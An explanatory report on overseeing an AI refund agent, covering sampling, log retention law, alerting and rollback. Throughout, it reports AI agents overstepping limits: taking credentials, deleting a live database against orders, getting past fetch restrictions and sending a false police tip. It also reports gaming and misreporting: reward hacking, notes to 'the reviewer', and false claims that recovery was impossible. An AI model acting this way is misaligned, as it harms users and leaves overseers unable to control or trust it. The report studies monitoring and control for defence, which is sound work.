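Recording only 10% of runs would save the shop $9 a day but lose the evidence for about nine of the ten forbidden refunds. A monitor that reviewed every run would cost more than the $400 a day the shop loses to these refunds, so it would be worthwhile only if it also caught other problems. A monitor that reviewed only the refunds could easily save more than it cost.

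Even with longer runs, storing traces still costs far less than having a model review them. The research traces that Deshpande and colleagues collected averaged 287,000 tokens. If an agent produced 100,000 such traces a day, six months of records would take up about 21 terabytes and cost $17 a day to store. Having a monitor model read each day's traces once would cost about $57,000 a day.

MLflow's *Sampling Strategies for Distributed Systems Observability* argues that teams shouldn't sample agent traces at all, because running the same prompt again may not recreate what the agent did. MLflow has an interest in this conclusion because it offers a product for recording complete agent traces, but storage costs are low enough to justify keeping every trace for any agent that handles money. The argument is weaker for an agent that only answers questions about opening hours.

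A company can also keep every trace without paying to store them all in a monitoring product. OpenTelemetry and MLflow both suggest sending the traces that the sampler rejects to cheaper storage. Searching that storage may be slow, but an investigator who needs a run from three months ago can usually wait an hour for it.

### Reviewing the riskiest runs first

Reviewing takes the most resources, so the shop should choose carefully which runs people read. Suppose the staff can read 200 a day, and a program picks out 500 higher-risk refunds, such as those that are unusually large, close to a time limit or paid to customers with several recent refunds. Suppose these 500 include eight of the ten forbidden refunds.

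| How the staff choose 200 runs | Chance of reading at least one forbidden refund that day | Average number read |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all 100,000 runs | 2% | 0.02 |
| At random from the 5,000 runs with a refund | 34% | 0.4 |
| 180 from the 500 higher-risk refunds, and 20 from all other runs | 97% | 2.9 |

The result depends on how well the program identifies risk. If the 500 contained only two of the forbidden refunds, the chance of reading at least one would fall to about 59%. Where possible, the program should also choose runs by what the agent did rather than by what staff believe about its surroundings. Anthropic notes that a test environment containing only fictional companies may appear to pose little risk. Relying on that belief would have given the six runs a low priority, but checking for outside connections would have put them at the top.

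The 20 runs a day from everywhere else are meant to find problems that nobody thought of. After 30 days the staff will have read 600 of them. Even if all are clean, up to 0.5% of the other runs, or about 500 a day, could still be bad, so it would make sense to have a monitor model read a larger random sample as well.

Staff must correct for this uneven selection before they calculate a failure rate. Suppose they find three forbidden refunds among the 200 runs, all in the higher-risk group. The 1.5% failure rate in this sample does not apply to all runs, because staff read higher-risk refunds far more often than other runs. They read 180 of the 500 higher-risk refunds, so each one represents about 2.8, and the three forbidden refunds suggest about eight in that group. Each of the other 20 runs represents nearly 5,000, so a single bad run among them would raise the day's estimate by about 5,000.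 Staff should therefore combine many days of reviews before estimating the failure rate for these other runs.

Staff can find patterns across runs better by sampling customers than by sampling individual runs. Suppose an agent gives one customer nine small refunds, each in a separate run. If staff choose 10% of customers at random and read everything the agent did for them, they have a 10% chance of seeing all nine refunds. If they choose 10% of runs at random, the chance is one in a billion.

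### Passwords and personal data in the records

An agent's conversations contain customers' personal data, so cheap storage alone doesn't justify keeping everything. Even when text capture is off, telemetry can contain secrets nobody meant to record.

Kröhling (2026), in *Where Sensitive Data Hides in OpenTelemetry® Pipelines, and How to Find It*, describes finding a bank's password in the records held by its monitoring company. A program had started with the password in its command line, and OpenTelemetry's Java instrumentation had copied the command line onto every span the program produced, so the password was recorded without any developer logging it. Kröhling also found login tokens in web addresses, customers' phone numbers in metrics, Wi-Fi passwords, tax numbers, and links that let anyone open signed contracts for 15 minutes.

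Kröhling's company, OllyGarden, sells tools for managing telemetry, and the examples come from organisations it works with, so they don't show how common such leaks are. Most came from test or development systems. The examples show that switching off the obviously sensitive fields helps little. An agent with command-line access adds to the risk because it may put a password into a command that the instrumentation records.

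Automatic redaction helps but can't catch everything. OpenTelemetry specifies that instrumentation should remove certain secrets from web addresses by default, but according to Kröhling, its list covers signed links to cloud storage and omits common login codes. A filter that looks for one format will also miss data in others, so a filter for tax numbers won't catch street addresses.

Redaction can also remove evidence. The shop can judge whether a refund was late without names, addresses or card numbers, but it needs the delivery date. If it hid customers' identities completely, it couldn't see that one person had collected nine refunds. It could instead replace each customer's name with a code that stays the same across runs, and let only a few investigators look up who the code belongs to.

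The evidence of an incident sometimes includes other people's secrets. In the Opus runs, the model took credentials and reached a company's live data, and the transcripts probably contain some of both. Anthropic has said it can't yet release most of the incident transcripts because it needs to protect the affected organisations.

### What European law requires

The EU AI Act imposes record-keeping duties on "high-risk" AI systems. Three of its articles matter most here:

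| Article | Who it concerns | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Anyone designing a high-risk system | The system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Providers, who develop the system or sell it under their own name | They must keep the automatic logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployers, who use the system in their work | They must monitor how the system operates and keep the logs they control for at least six months |

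The European Commission's *Article 12* requires records that help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, monitor the system after its release, and help deployers monitor its operation. It prescribes specific contents only for certain biometric systems, which must record details such as the time of each use and who checked the result. For other systems, it doesn't specify whether logs must include the text of conversations. It doesn't expressly forbid sampling either, but a provider that discarded 99% of runs at random would find it hard to argue that its logs could identify risky situations.

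These duties don't apply yet. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, partly because the technical standards that companies need weren't ready. The amendment, as published on EUR-Lex, sets two starting dates:

- 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, as listed in Annex III, such as recruitment or credit scoring
- 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because they are part of regulated products, as listed in Annex I, such as medical devices

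European Parliament Research's *AI Act* timeline (2025), last updated on 21 October 2026, confirms both dates. Older compliance guides may still give August 2026.

The text in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the amendment did not change the wording of the three articles. But it lets the European Commission limit some duties, including those in Articles 12 and 19, for regulated products whose own safety laws already give at least equal protection. Systems in use before the starting dates are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

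The refund agent is probably not high-risk, because ordinary customer service isn't on either list. If the shop used a similar agent to screen job applicants, it would have to keep the agent's logs for six months, starting in December 2027. Deleting conversations after 30 days and traces after 90 might then break the law. A 30-day limit would also have deleted the transcripts of Anthropic's April incidents before the July review, but a six-month limit would have preserved them.

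The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), by contrast, allows a company to collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, and to keep it in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires. The amended AI Act leaves the GDPR in force, and Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* says other laws, particularly on personal data, may override the six-month minimum. That minimum doesn't apply to the refund agent, so if the shop has customers in the EU, the GDPR is likely to be the main limit on how long it keeps their conversations.

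The shop can satisfy most of these demands by keeping different records for different periods. It might keep the amount, the days since delivery, the policy version and the run's identifier for two years, because its accountants need them. It could delete the conversations after six months, once most disputes and late returns have appeared. During an investigation, staff should be able to exempt the relevant conversations from deletion. Companies that the EU's AI Office supervises directly will also need that ability, because the amended Act lets the Office order them to retain data.

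The staff also have to be able to find the records. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often can't prove that the policies cover a particular AI system or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs. The shop could test this every few months by asking someone who didn't build the system to find the conversation behind a refund from five months ago.

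## When should an agent's behaviour alert a person, and what stops the alerts from being ignored?

Reviewing an agent's runs prevents harm only if somebody acts on the results. The staff responsible for the refund agent have to decide which runs should interrupt the on-call engineer at once with a page and which can wait as tickets. They also have to keep the alerts few and accurate enough that people still read them.

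### What deserves a page

Google wants a monitoring system to send an engineer a page only for an urgent problem that the engineer can act on and that is harming users or soon will. The response should also require thought, because a program can handle a routine one. Engineers can respond with urgency only a few times a day before they tire. Ewaschuk's *My Philosophy on Alerting*, the essay on which Google based these rules, calls an alert broken if it is right less than half the time, and says that even one that is wrong 10% of the time deserves a closer look.

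The rule about users needs adapting for the refund agent, because most forbidden refunds harm the shop and not the customer. The shop could keep the other tests and replace "users" with "anyone the agent can harm", including the shop itself. A $4,000 payment to the wrong person would then justify waking somebody if the bank can still stop it, while a $15 refund two days past the limit could wait until morning. Google also tells engineers never to send an alert just because something seems odd, except when they are auditing the security of a narrow part of a system. Overseeing an agent that can pay out money is closer to that exception than to running a website.

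### Alerts based on the error budget

Reliability engineers often base pages on the error budget. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* recommends measuring how fast the service is using it up:

burn rate = share of events that are bad / error budget

share of the budget spent = burn rate × time elapsed / length of the budget period

At a burn rate of 1, the budget lasts exactly to the end of the period. A 30-day period has 720 hours, so an hour at a burn rate of 14.4 spends 14.4 × 1/720, or 2% of the budget. Google suggests these starting points:

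| Budget spent | Over | Burn rate | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 hour | 14.4 | Page |
| 5% | 6 hours | 6 | Page |
| 10% | 3 days | 1 | Ticket |

Google also recommends checking a shorter window, such as the last five minutes for the one-hour alert, so that the alert stops soon after the problem does.

With a 99% behaviour objective, the refund agent's budget is 1%, so the one-hour alert fires when more than 14.4% of the past hour's runs are bad, or about 600 of 4,167. If a faulty update suddenly made 20% of runs fail, the alert would fire after about 43 minutes, assuming the runs were graded immediately. This is a reasonable way to detect a sudden collapse in quality.

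The ten forbidden refunds could happen every day for years without triggering any of these alerts by themselves. They make up 0.01% of runs, a burn rate of 0.01. Even if all ten happened in the same hour, that hour's burn rate would be 0.24, below the table's lowest threshold of 1.

A narrower objective would help a little. If the shop requires 99.9% of its 5,000 daily refunds to be permitted, ten forbidden refunds in a day give a burn rate of 2. That rate is enough to open a ticket, but the alert would page someone only if several of the ten fell within one hour.

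Burn-rate alerts also work badly when there are very few requests or the objective is very low. In Google's example of a service with ten requests an hour and a 99.9% objective, one failure uses 14% of the month's budget and pages somebody immediately. A company might well set an objective as low as 90% for an agent that does difficult work. An hour in which everything fails then uses only 1.4% of the month's budget, so the one-hour alert can never fire, and the six-hour alert fires only after 3.6 hours of total failure.

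Ewaschuk makes an exception for a known cause that produces too few failures to stand out from the ordinary ones. Engineers may then have to set an alert on the cause itself. The forbidden refunds fit this exception, so the shop would need an alert on each suspected one, which creates a different problem.

### Why most alerts about rare mistakes are false

Suppose a monitor model reads all 100,000 runs. It flags 90% of the forbidden refunds and wrongly flags only 1% of the good runs. On an average day it produces nine true alerts and about 1,000 false ones. Its precision, the share of flagged runs that are truly bad, is 9/1,009, or 0.9%. The general formula is:

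precision = (recall × share of bad runs) / (recall × share of bad runs + false-positive rate × share of good runs)

The false-positive rate is the share of good runs that the monitor wrongly flags. This table keeps recall at 90% and allows five minutes to read each alert:

| False-positive rate | False alerts a day | True alerts a day | Precision | Reading time a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 9 | 0.9% | 84 hours |
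| 0.1% | 100 | 9 | 8.3% | 9 hours |
| 0.009% | 9 | 9 | 50% | 1.5 hours |
| 0.001% | 1 | 9 | 90% | 50 minutes |

To pass Ewaschuk's 50% test, the monitor can wrongly flag at most about one good run in 11,000. To confirm a rate that low, the shop would have to test the monitor on more than 33,000 runs known to be good and see no false alert, because *n* clean results put an upper bound of about 3/*n* on the false-alert rate.

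Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* makes the same argument about software that detects computer break-ins. Under reasonable assumptions, the false-alarm rate limits such a system's usefulness, because attacks are so rare among ordinary events. Better recall barely raises precision. If the shop's monitor caught all ten forbidden refunds, its precision would rise only from 0.9% to 1.0%.

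Checking fewer good runs helps much more. If the monitor checks only the 5,000 runs that include a refund, it produces about 50 false alerts and the same nine true ones. This raises precision to 15% without improving the monitor.

### How people respond to frequent false alarms

Alert fatigue is the tendency of people to miss or dismiss alerts when most of them need no action. Hospitals have studied it for longer than AI companies have. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) counted all 2.56 million alarms from the monitors of 461 intensive-care patients over 31 days. Audible alarms averaged 187 per bed per day. Four nurse scientists examined 12,671 alarms that had signalled abnormal heart rhythms and judged 88.8% of them false.

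Many true alarms didn't need a response either. Of 168 correct alarms for a fast and potentially dangerous rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to treat. Drew and colleagues didn't measure how nurses responded, but they describe a separate case in which a patient died after several low-heart-rate alarms that no one on the unit recalled hearing. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue contributed to the death.

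*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) measured how 112 primary-care clinicians responded to 1.27 million software reminders, for tests and vaccinations among other things. Clinicians' acceptance rate was 30% lower for each additional reminder per patient visit. It was also 10% lower for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw made no clear difference.

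Clinicians' acceptance of six newly introduced reminders also did not decline over the following months, although it would have if they had simply grown used to them. The study was observational, and declining a reminder can be the right decision, but the results suggest the shop should first reduce repeated and uninformative alerts.

Security teams have a problem closer to the shop's. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed four years of network alerts from a security operations centre, a team that watches an organisation's computers for attacks. The centre, at a US supercomputing facility, had nine staff and received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Of these, 0.01% were connected with successful attacks and at least another 27% came from failed attacks.

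About half the alerts (49%) were benign triggers, meaning that the software had correctly detected something but the organisation had a legitimate reason for it. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic), which draws on interviews with 21 security practitioners, also reports that they attributed most "false positives" to benign triggers. The shop's equivalent would be a late refund that a manager had approved as a goodwill gesture. If the approval was recorded outside the transcript, the monitor would need access to that record, because reading the transcript more accurately wouldn't prevent the alert.

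Even with so many alerts, the centre could miss attacks. Eleven attacks succeeded during the four years, and the network alerts could not have revealed four of them, so reducing false alarms would not have helped with those four.

Evidence from on-call software teams is thinner. Google reports that the team running Bigtable, its internal database, once received huge numbers of pages and emails because a small share of requests was very slow. Engineers spent so long looking for the few useful alerts that they often missed problems that affected users. The team temporarily relaxed its objective and turned off the email alerts, which gave it time to fix the underlying faults. Google gives no alert counts and had no comparison group, so this is an experienced team's account of what worked for it.

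### Do people read an agent's permission requests?

Claude Code can ask the user for permission before it runs a command. Each request is in effect an alert that the user must answer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported 93%.

Most commands are harmless, so the approval rate would be high even if people read every request. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude asks them to approve, which suggests that they read some requests carefully. But a plan also gives them more to disagree with than a single command does.

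Anthropic tested this more directly by paying 1,053 professional testers to do a coding task. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Partway through, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% of testers refused when the command appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

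The testers weren't working on their own projects and may have been less careful than real developers. Anthropic also had a product to promote, an automatic classifier that replaces most approval requests. Even so, the result is evidence against asking for frequent approvals. If the shop asked its staff to approve all 5,000 refunds a day and they did no better than these testers, they would stop one or two of the ten forbidden ones.

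The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved and allowed six that testers stopped. Its block rate did not change with session length.

Some users avoid permission requests. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let at least some shell commands run without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. So if alerts annoy people too often, they may turn off the protection that produces them.

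### The correct flags that Anthropic's reviewers dismissed

Expert reviewers can also dismiss correct alerts. In August 2026, Anthropic reported this problem in its checks on training environments, the simulated tasks in which its models practise. Some environments are faulty and reward a model for cheating. Automated monitors flag suspicious environments, and a person decides whether each flag is right. Reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

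Anthropic doesn't say how many flags its reviewers wrongly dismissed, or why. Workload seems a likely cause, since Anthropic says that by spring it was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them. Some flags may also have been hard to judge. The rarity of bad environments is probably not the main explanation. During a month-long freeze that began in April, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix and reinstated them only after fixing them. If 10% of the refund agent's runs were bad, 91% of the flags from the monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would be correct.

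When Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating, the model became willing to attack simulated computer systems to complete its tasks. Anthropic suspects that the remaining flaws in its quality control may have contributed to incidents involving its released models. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and trying to make its monitors more precise.

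A wrongly dismissed flag can do more damage than a violation the monitor never flagged. If the monitor misses a forbidden refund, someone may still find it in a random sample. But if the monitor flags the refund and a reviewer marks the run as acceptable, colleagues have less reason to look again, and developers may use the wrong label to adjust the monitor.

### Use fixed rules where the policy is clear

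The shop can use rules to block the clearest cases, so the monitor doesn't have to catch them. A refund tool that checks the delivery date will block late refunds with almost no false alarms, provided the data and the rule are right. Claude Code has "hard deny" rules for the same purpose. Anthropic designed Claude Code's classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, and organisations can add their own rules.

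A single blocked action needn't alert anyone, because the agent can usually find an acceptable alternative. Repeated blocks deserve attention, since the agent may be confused or someone may be manipulating it. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session.

Fixed rules miss anything they don't describe. They also lower the monitor's precision, which is the share of its alerts that are correct. If rules stop six of the ten forbidden refunds, the monitor catches an average of 3.6 of the other four each day. It still produces about 50 false alerts from the refund runs, so its precision falls from 15% to 7%. The shop is much better off, but a manager who looks only at precision might think the monitor has got worse.

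### Add a second monitor

A second monitor can check the first one's flags before a person sees them. Anthropic built Claude Code's classifier this way. The first stage makes a quick yes-or-no decision and tends to block unclear cases. If it flags an action, the second stage reads the same input and reasons about it before deciding.

Anthropic tested an early version on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. The next table applies its error rates to the shop, assuming that a monitor did equally well on whole runs:

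| | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Good actions wrongly flagged | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Unauthorised actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| False alerts a day at the shop | 8,500 | 400 |
| Forbidden refunds flagged a day, out of ten | 9.3 | 8.3 |
| Precision | 0.1% | 2% |

The second stage removes 95% of the false alerts but also wrongly dismisses about one forbidden refund a day. This is worthwhile if the staff can't read 8,500 alerts. If both stages checked only the refund runs, there would be about 20 false alerts a day and precision would reach 29%. But with only 52 test cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

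In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, it might take "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite shared work. A third reading of the same conversation might well repeat that mistake.

Adding new evidence may work better than reading the same evidence twice. Roelofs et al. (2024) combined weak alerts from security tools at a company with more than 50,000 employees. Their model detected all 592 known attacks with two false positives. It couldn't detect attacks that set off no alerts, so the company may have missed some. The shop could similarly combine the monitor's flag with the payment ledger, the customer's refund history and managers' recorded approvals.

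### Sort and group the alerts

People respond faster to alarms marked as more severe. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, recorded 396,011 monitor alarms in three Swedish hospitals. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm a high-severity alarm and 132 seconds to confirm a low-severity one. Busy hours barely slowed their response to high-severity alarms. It took 128 more alarms per hour to add one second to that response time, compared with about five for low-severity alarms.

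The shop might use three levels:

| What happened | Response |
|---|---|
| A suspected forbidden refund of more than $1,000, or a sudden rise in forbidden refunds | Page |
| A smaller refund that both the monitor and another record suggest was forbidden | Ticket, for the same working day |
| A flag from the monitor with nothing else to support it | A queue that staff review by sampling |

When a serious case is assigned too low a level, people can respond late or not at all. A quarter of the low-severity alarms in the Swedish study waited nearly 15 minutes or longer. At the shop, a fraudster who kept every refund below $1,000 would not trigger a page unless the total rose sharply. Staff should therefore read a random sample of the lowest-level cases and check whether any belonged at a higher level.

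Grouping reduces the repeated alerts that Ancker and colleagues found unhelpful. If 300 accounts claim that one parcel arrived empty, staff need one alert listing the 300 runs. Google points out that a severe failure can set off the one-hour, six-hour and three-day alerts together, so the alerting system should suppress the duplicates. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) found that security rules caused significantly more work for analysts if they didn't limit repeated alerts or didn't distinguish successful attacks from failed ones. One security centre applied the paper's design principles and reduced its workload while maintaining coverage.

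But grouping alerts can hide a serious one. Forty alerts about the holiday rule might include a refund that also went to the wrong customer. If staff open only the first alert and close the group, they will miss it. They could reduce this risk by always opening the alert for the largest payment and a few others at random, and by starting a new group when the customer, the rule or the agent's version changes.

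### Put an end date on exceptions

When a rule keeps raising the same false alert, the easiest remedy is to add an exception. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) examined 8,234 changes made over nine years to SigmaHQ, a public collection of rules for detecting attacks. Maintainers added exceptions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. An estimated 86.7% of exceptions were still in force three years after they were added. Exceptions lasted about as long on rules that were the collection's only protection against a type of attack as on other rules.

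Each exception may have been sensible when somebody added it. Whoever is dealing with the noise urgently needs to add one, but nobody is responsible for removing it later. An attacker may also be able to exploit it. Of the exceptions based on a file's location or name, 64.1% would apply to any program whose user chose a suitable filename, which requires no special permissions.

The shop could easily make the same mistake. Suppose a postal strike causes hundreds of false alerts, so the staff set the monitor to ignore late refunds if the customer mentions the strike. Any customer can mention it, even months after it has ended. It would be safer to base the exception on the courier's own record of delayed parcels and to let it expire after 30 days unless somebody renews it. The staff could also keep recording the alerts that the exception suppresses and read a few each week.

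### Make someone responsible for each alert

Ewaschuk recommends tracking every alert in a system that shows who is dealing with it. Alerts that go only to a mailing list or chat channel soon go unread. A team should also review its pages weekly. If engineers repeatedly investigate an alert and find nothing wrong, the team should remove the alerting rule, lower its urgency or collect better data.

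Removing noisy alerts is good practice for most software faults, because users will usually notice a serious failure anyway, but it is riskier when an agent fails silently. A monitor whose alerts are wrong 85% of the time might still be the shop's only way to find refunds the agent paid to end an argument. Sending those alerts to a queue that a person reviews, instead of paging someone, would reduce interruptions without losing those cases.

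The person responsible should also have to give a reason for dismissing an alert. For a late refund, they should record the delivery date, the limit that applied and any approval, not just "looks fine". This might add two minutes to each of the 59 daily alerts from the refund runs, or about two hours a day. A second person could check a random sample of dismissed alerts, as well as every dismissed alert about a large payment.

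Managers should be careful about judging a monitor only by the share of its alerts that reviewers confirm. Tired reviewers who dismiss true alerts make the monitor look less precise than it is. If developers respond by making it flag fewer runs, its recall falls, and nobody notices that the reviewers' mistakes prompted the change.

### Test the reviewers as well as the monitor

Planting test cases among real alerts can show where the process loses true alerts. *SAIBERSOC* (2020) proposes injecting artificial attacks into a security centre's alerts, then measuring separately how accurately analysts identify each attack and how well they investigate it. Anthropic's experiment with the dangerous command was a similar test. Approving that command caused no harm because the experiment changed only the text on the screen.

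Suppose the shop plants 40 forbidden refunds in a month, using test accounts that can't receive money:

| Stage | Planted refunds remaining | Share passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Planted among the runs | 40 | |
| Flagged by the monitor | 36 | 90% |
| Confirmed by a reviewer | 27 | 75% |

The whole process finds 67.5% of the planted refunds, although the monitor's recall is 90%. A perfect monitor would raise the total only to 75%, while perfect reviewers would raise it to 90%. The shop should therefore start with the reviewers, perhaps by giving them fewer alerts or better evidence. With only 36 cases, though, the reviewers' true rate could be from about 59% to 86%, so the staff should combine several months of results before interpreting small differences.

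The test should require reviewers to give a reason as well as a verdict, because a reviewer who rejects a bad refund for the wrong reason may approve the next bad one.

Planted cases measure performance only on the kinds of mistake somebody thought to plant, and reviewers may learn to recognise the planted cases. Google similarly warns that successful artificial traffic can hide a fault that affects only real users. The shop could make its tests more realistic by copying past forbidden refunds, including some it found only through an audit or a complaint, and changing the details. It should also exclude planted cases from its counts of real failures.

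## Can a team act in time once it learns that an agent has gone wrong?

Once a reviewer confirms an alert, the team has to stop the agent and limit the damage. Reliability engineers have well-tested ways to do this for web services, such as restoring an older version, releasing changes gradually, cutting off failing components and slowing down traffic. These methods can prevent further harm, but they can't recall an email or a payment that the agent has already sent.

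### How much time does the team have?

Staff can prevent the harm from an action only if:

detection delay + response time < time until the action becomes final

Detection delay is the time between the action and the moment a responsible person knows of it. Response time is how long that person then takes to block or reverse the action. The right-hand side varies greatly, even for one agent:

| What the refund agent does | When it becomes final | What staff can still do afterwards |
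|---|---|---|
| Changes a delivery address | When the parcel leaves the warehouse | Ask the courier to redirect it |
| Issues a refund | When the payment system sends the money | Ask the customer to return it |
| Deletes an order record | When the last backup containing it expires | Rebuild it from other records |
| Tells one customer another's address | Immediately | Warn the person affected |

Suppose the payment system sends refunds at once, the monitor takes 30 minutes to raise an alert, and an engineer takes another 10 to respond. The response then comes 40 minutes after the money has been sent. If the shop held each refund for an hour first, the engineer would have 20 minutes to spare. Customers would hardly notice, because refunds often take days to reach a bank account. A database can similarly hide a deleted record for 30 days before erasing it.

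Responding faster usually gains less. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that giving Google's on-call engineers an AI-written hypothesis about an incident's cause cut average mitigation time by 10%. Even if that reduction applied to all 40 of the shop's minutes, it would save only four minutes.

### Restoring an older version

In a rollback, engineers replace a faulty version with the last one that worked. An agent's behaviour depends on its model, instructions, tool descriptions, policy text and any notes saved from earlier runs, so restoring one of these may not be enough. If the shop brings back last week's instructions but its provider has since changed the model, the agent may keep making the same mistake. If the faulty version saved a note that the 60-day limit covers every purchase, the older version will read that note too. The shop needs a record of which versions ran together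 and a provider that still offers the old model.

Rollback is also getting riskier for ordinary software. Papapanagiotou and colleagues explain that when AI agents write much of the code, dozens of other changes may soon follow a faulty one. Rolling back past the fault would also remove any security fixes among those changes. Google prefers to switch off a single feature, then quickly make a targeted repair that AI helps to write. The shop could likewise take away the refund tool and leave the agent answering questions about deliveries.

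Rollback works best when the faulty version hasn't affected anything outside the system. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview because the model showed signs of reward hacking, which means earning rewards without doing the assigned task. The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer", even in tasks with no mention of one. Anthropic resumed from a copy saved before the behaviour appeared, and changed the training environments. Rolling back a deployed agent doesn't undo its actions, so a shop that restores an earlier version after three days still has to sort out the refunds the agent handled in that time.

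### Releasing a new version to a few customers first

Many teams give a new version a small share of the traffic and compare it with the old one before increasing that share. This works well for common mistakes. If the shop gives a new version 5% of its runs, that version handles about 830 in four hours. A rise in bad runs from 1% to 3% would mean about 25 bad runs instead of eight, which staff would notice if they graded the runs promptly.

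Sending a new version only a small share of traffic works less well for rare mistakes. Suppose the new version makes forbidden refunds twice as often as the old one. With 5% of the traffic, it would average one a day, while the old version would average 0.5 on the same share. After 20 days, that would be about 20 forbidden refunds instead of ten. If staff rejected the new version at 16 or more, they would have an 84% chance of catching the problem and a 5% chance of rejecting a version that was no worse. With all the traffic, they would have the same evidence after one day. Either way, the new version would make about ten extra forbidden refunds before staff could be reasonably sure it was worse.

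Gradual release helps much more when the evidence takes a fixed time to arrive. If staff learn about bad refunds only two weeks later, when returns fail to arrive, the faulty version makes 140 extra forbidden refunds in that time at full traffic, but seven at 5% of traffic.

Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect the usual waiting periods in gradual releases to become a bottleneck as AI speeds up software changes, and they want automated checks that work at machine speed. Faster checks would help with common faults, but the time needed to detect the shop's rare faults depends mainly on how many refunds the new version has handled.

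### Cutting off a failing component

A circuit breaker is software that stops sending requests to a component after too many of them have failed. After a pause, it lets a few requests through and restores normal traffic if they succeed. A standard circuit breaker would not stop the forbidden refunds, because the payment server handles each of them successfully. The shop would need one that responds to the agent's behaviour, such as a sudden rise in refunds or in attempts to break a fixed rule.

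Google's guardrails for the agents that help run its systems include circuit breakers and rate limits, mainly to stop runaway loops and excessive use of resources. A rate limit slows an agent without stopping it. Suppose the shop averages 208 refunds an hour and sets a limit of 500. If a faulty update made the agent pay $40 to every customer, the limit would keep the loss to $20,000 an hour instead of about $167,000. However, it would also delay refunds to customers who were owed money, and it wouldn't stop ten forbidden refunds spread over a day.

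### Stopping the agent

Ending the agent's process may not be enough, because a script the agent scheduled earlier can still run. Staff also need to withdraw the agent's credentials and cancel its scheduled work. Google engineers can use what Papapanagiotou and colleagues call a "Red Button" to pause all agent actions under way, block new ones, or make agents everywhere ask for approval again.

Stopping an agent abruptly can also cause damage. The refund agent might have cancelled an order but not yet placed the replacement. It might also have sent a payment request without receiving the reply, so nobody knows whether the customer has the money. If someone then repeats the request, the shop may pay twice. Payment systems can prevent this by giving each payment a unique identifier and ignoring repeats.

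The shop's agent starts about 69 runs a minute. If each lasts nine seconds, about ten are under way at any moment, and staff could check those by hand after stopping the agent. A company with hundreds of coding agents that work for hours would need software that stops each agent between steps and records what it has left unfinished.

### The database that Replit's agent deleted

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had told the agent to make no more changes without permission. But according to his public posts, it ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

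Lemkin questioned the agent and then tried to recover the data:

| Question | What the agent reported | What Lemkin found |
|---|---|---|
| Had it deleted the data? | Yes | The records were gone |
| Did it have permission? | No | His instructions forbade the change |
| Why did it do it? | It had panicked when queries came back empty | Nothing that could confirm this |
| Could he restore the data? | No, rollback was impossible | Rollback worked |

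The agent's wrong answer about recovery could have done the most further harm, because if Lemkin had believed it, he might have rebuilt the records by hand or overwritten something he needed. Staff can use an agent's report to decide where to look, but they should check the damage against the database and try the recovery tools themselves, first on a copy if possible.

Recovery worked because Replit kept backups that the agent's command hadn't touched. An agent with permission to delete the backups too could have made the loss permanent. Restoring a backup can also discard legitimate changes made after it was taken, so a team should practise restoring and measure how much work it would lose.

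Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones and said it was working on a mode that would let the agent plan without changing anything. Both measures address the main weakness, which was that the ban on changes existed only in the agent's instructions and no software enforced it.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

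Lemkin learned of the deletion while he was still working with the agent. Anthropic took much longer to discover a false murder tip that one of its models had sent to the police. It disclosed the tip on 9 October 2026, along with other actions by Claude on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts these actions into four groups:

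- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting sensitive forms that Claude should not have submitted
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using services that shorten web addresses to get around limits in Claude's tool for fetching pages

Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal effects and were much less serious than the break-ins it disclosed in July.

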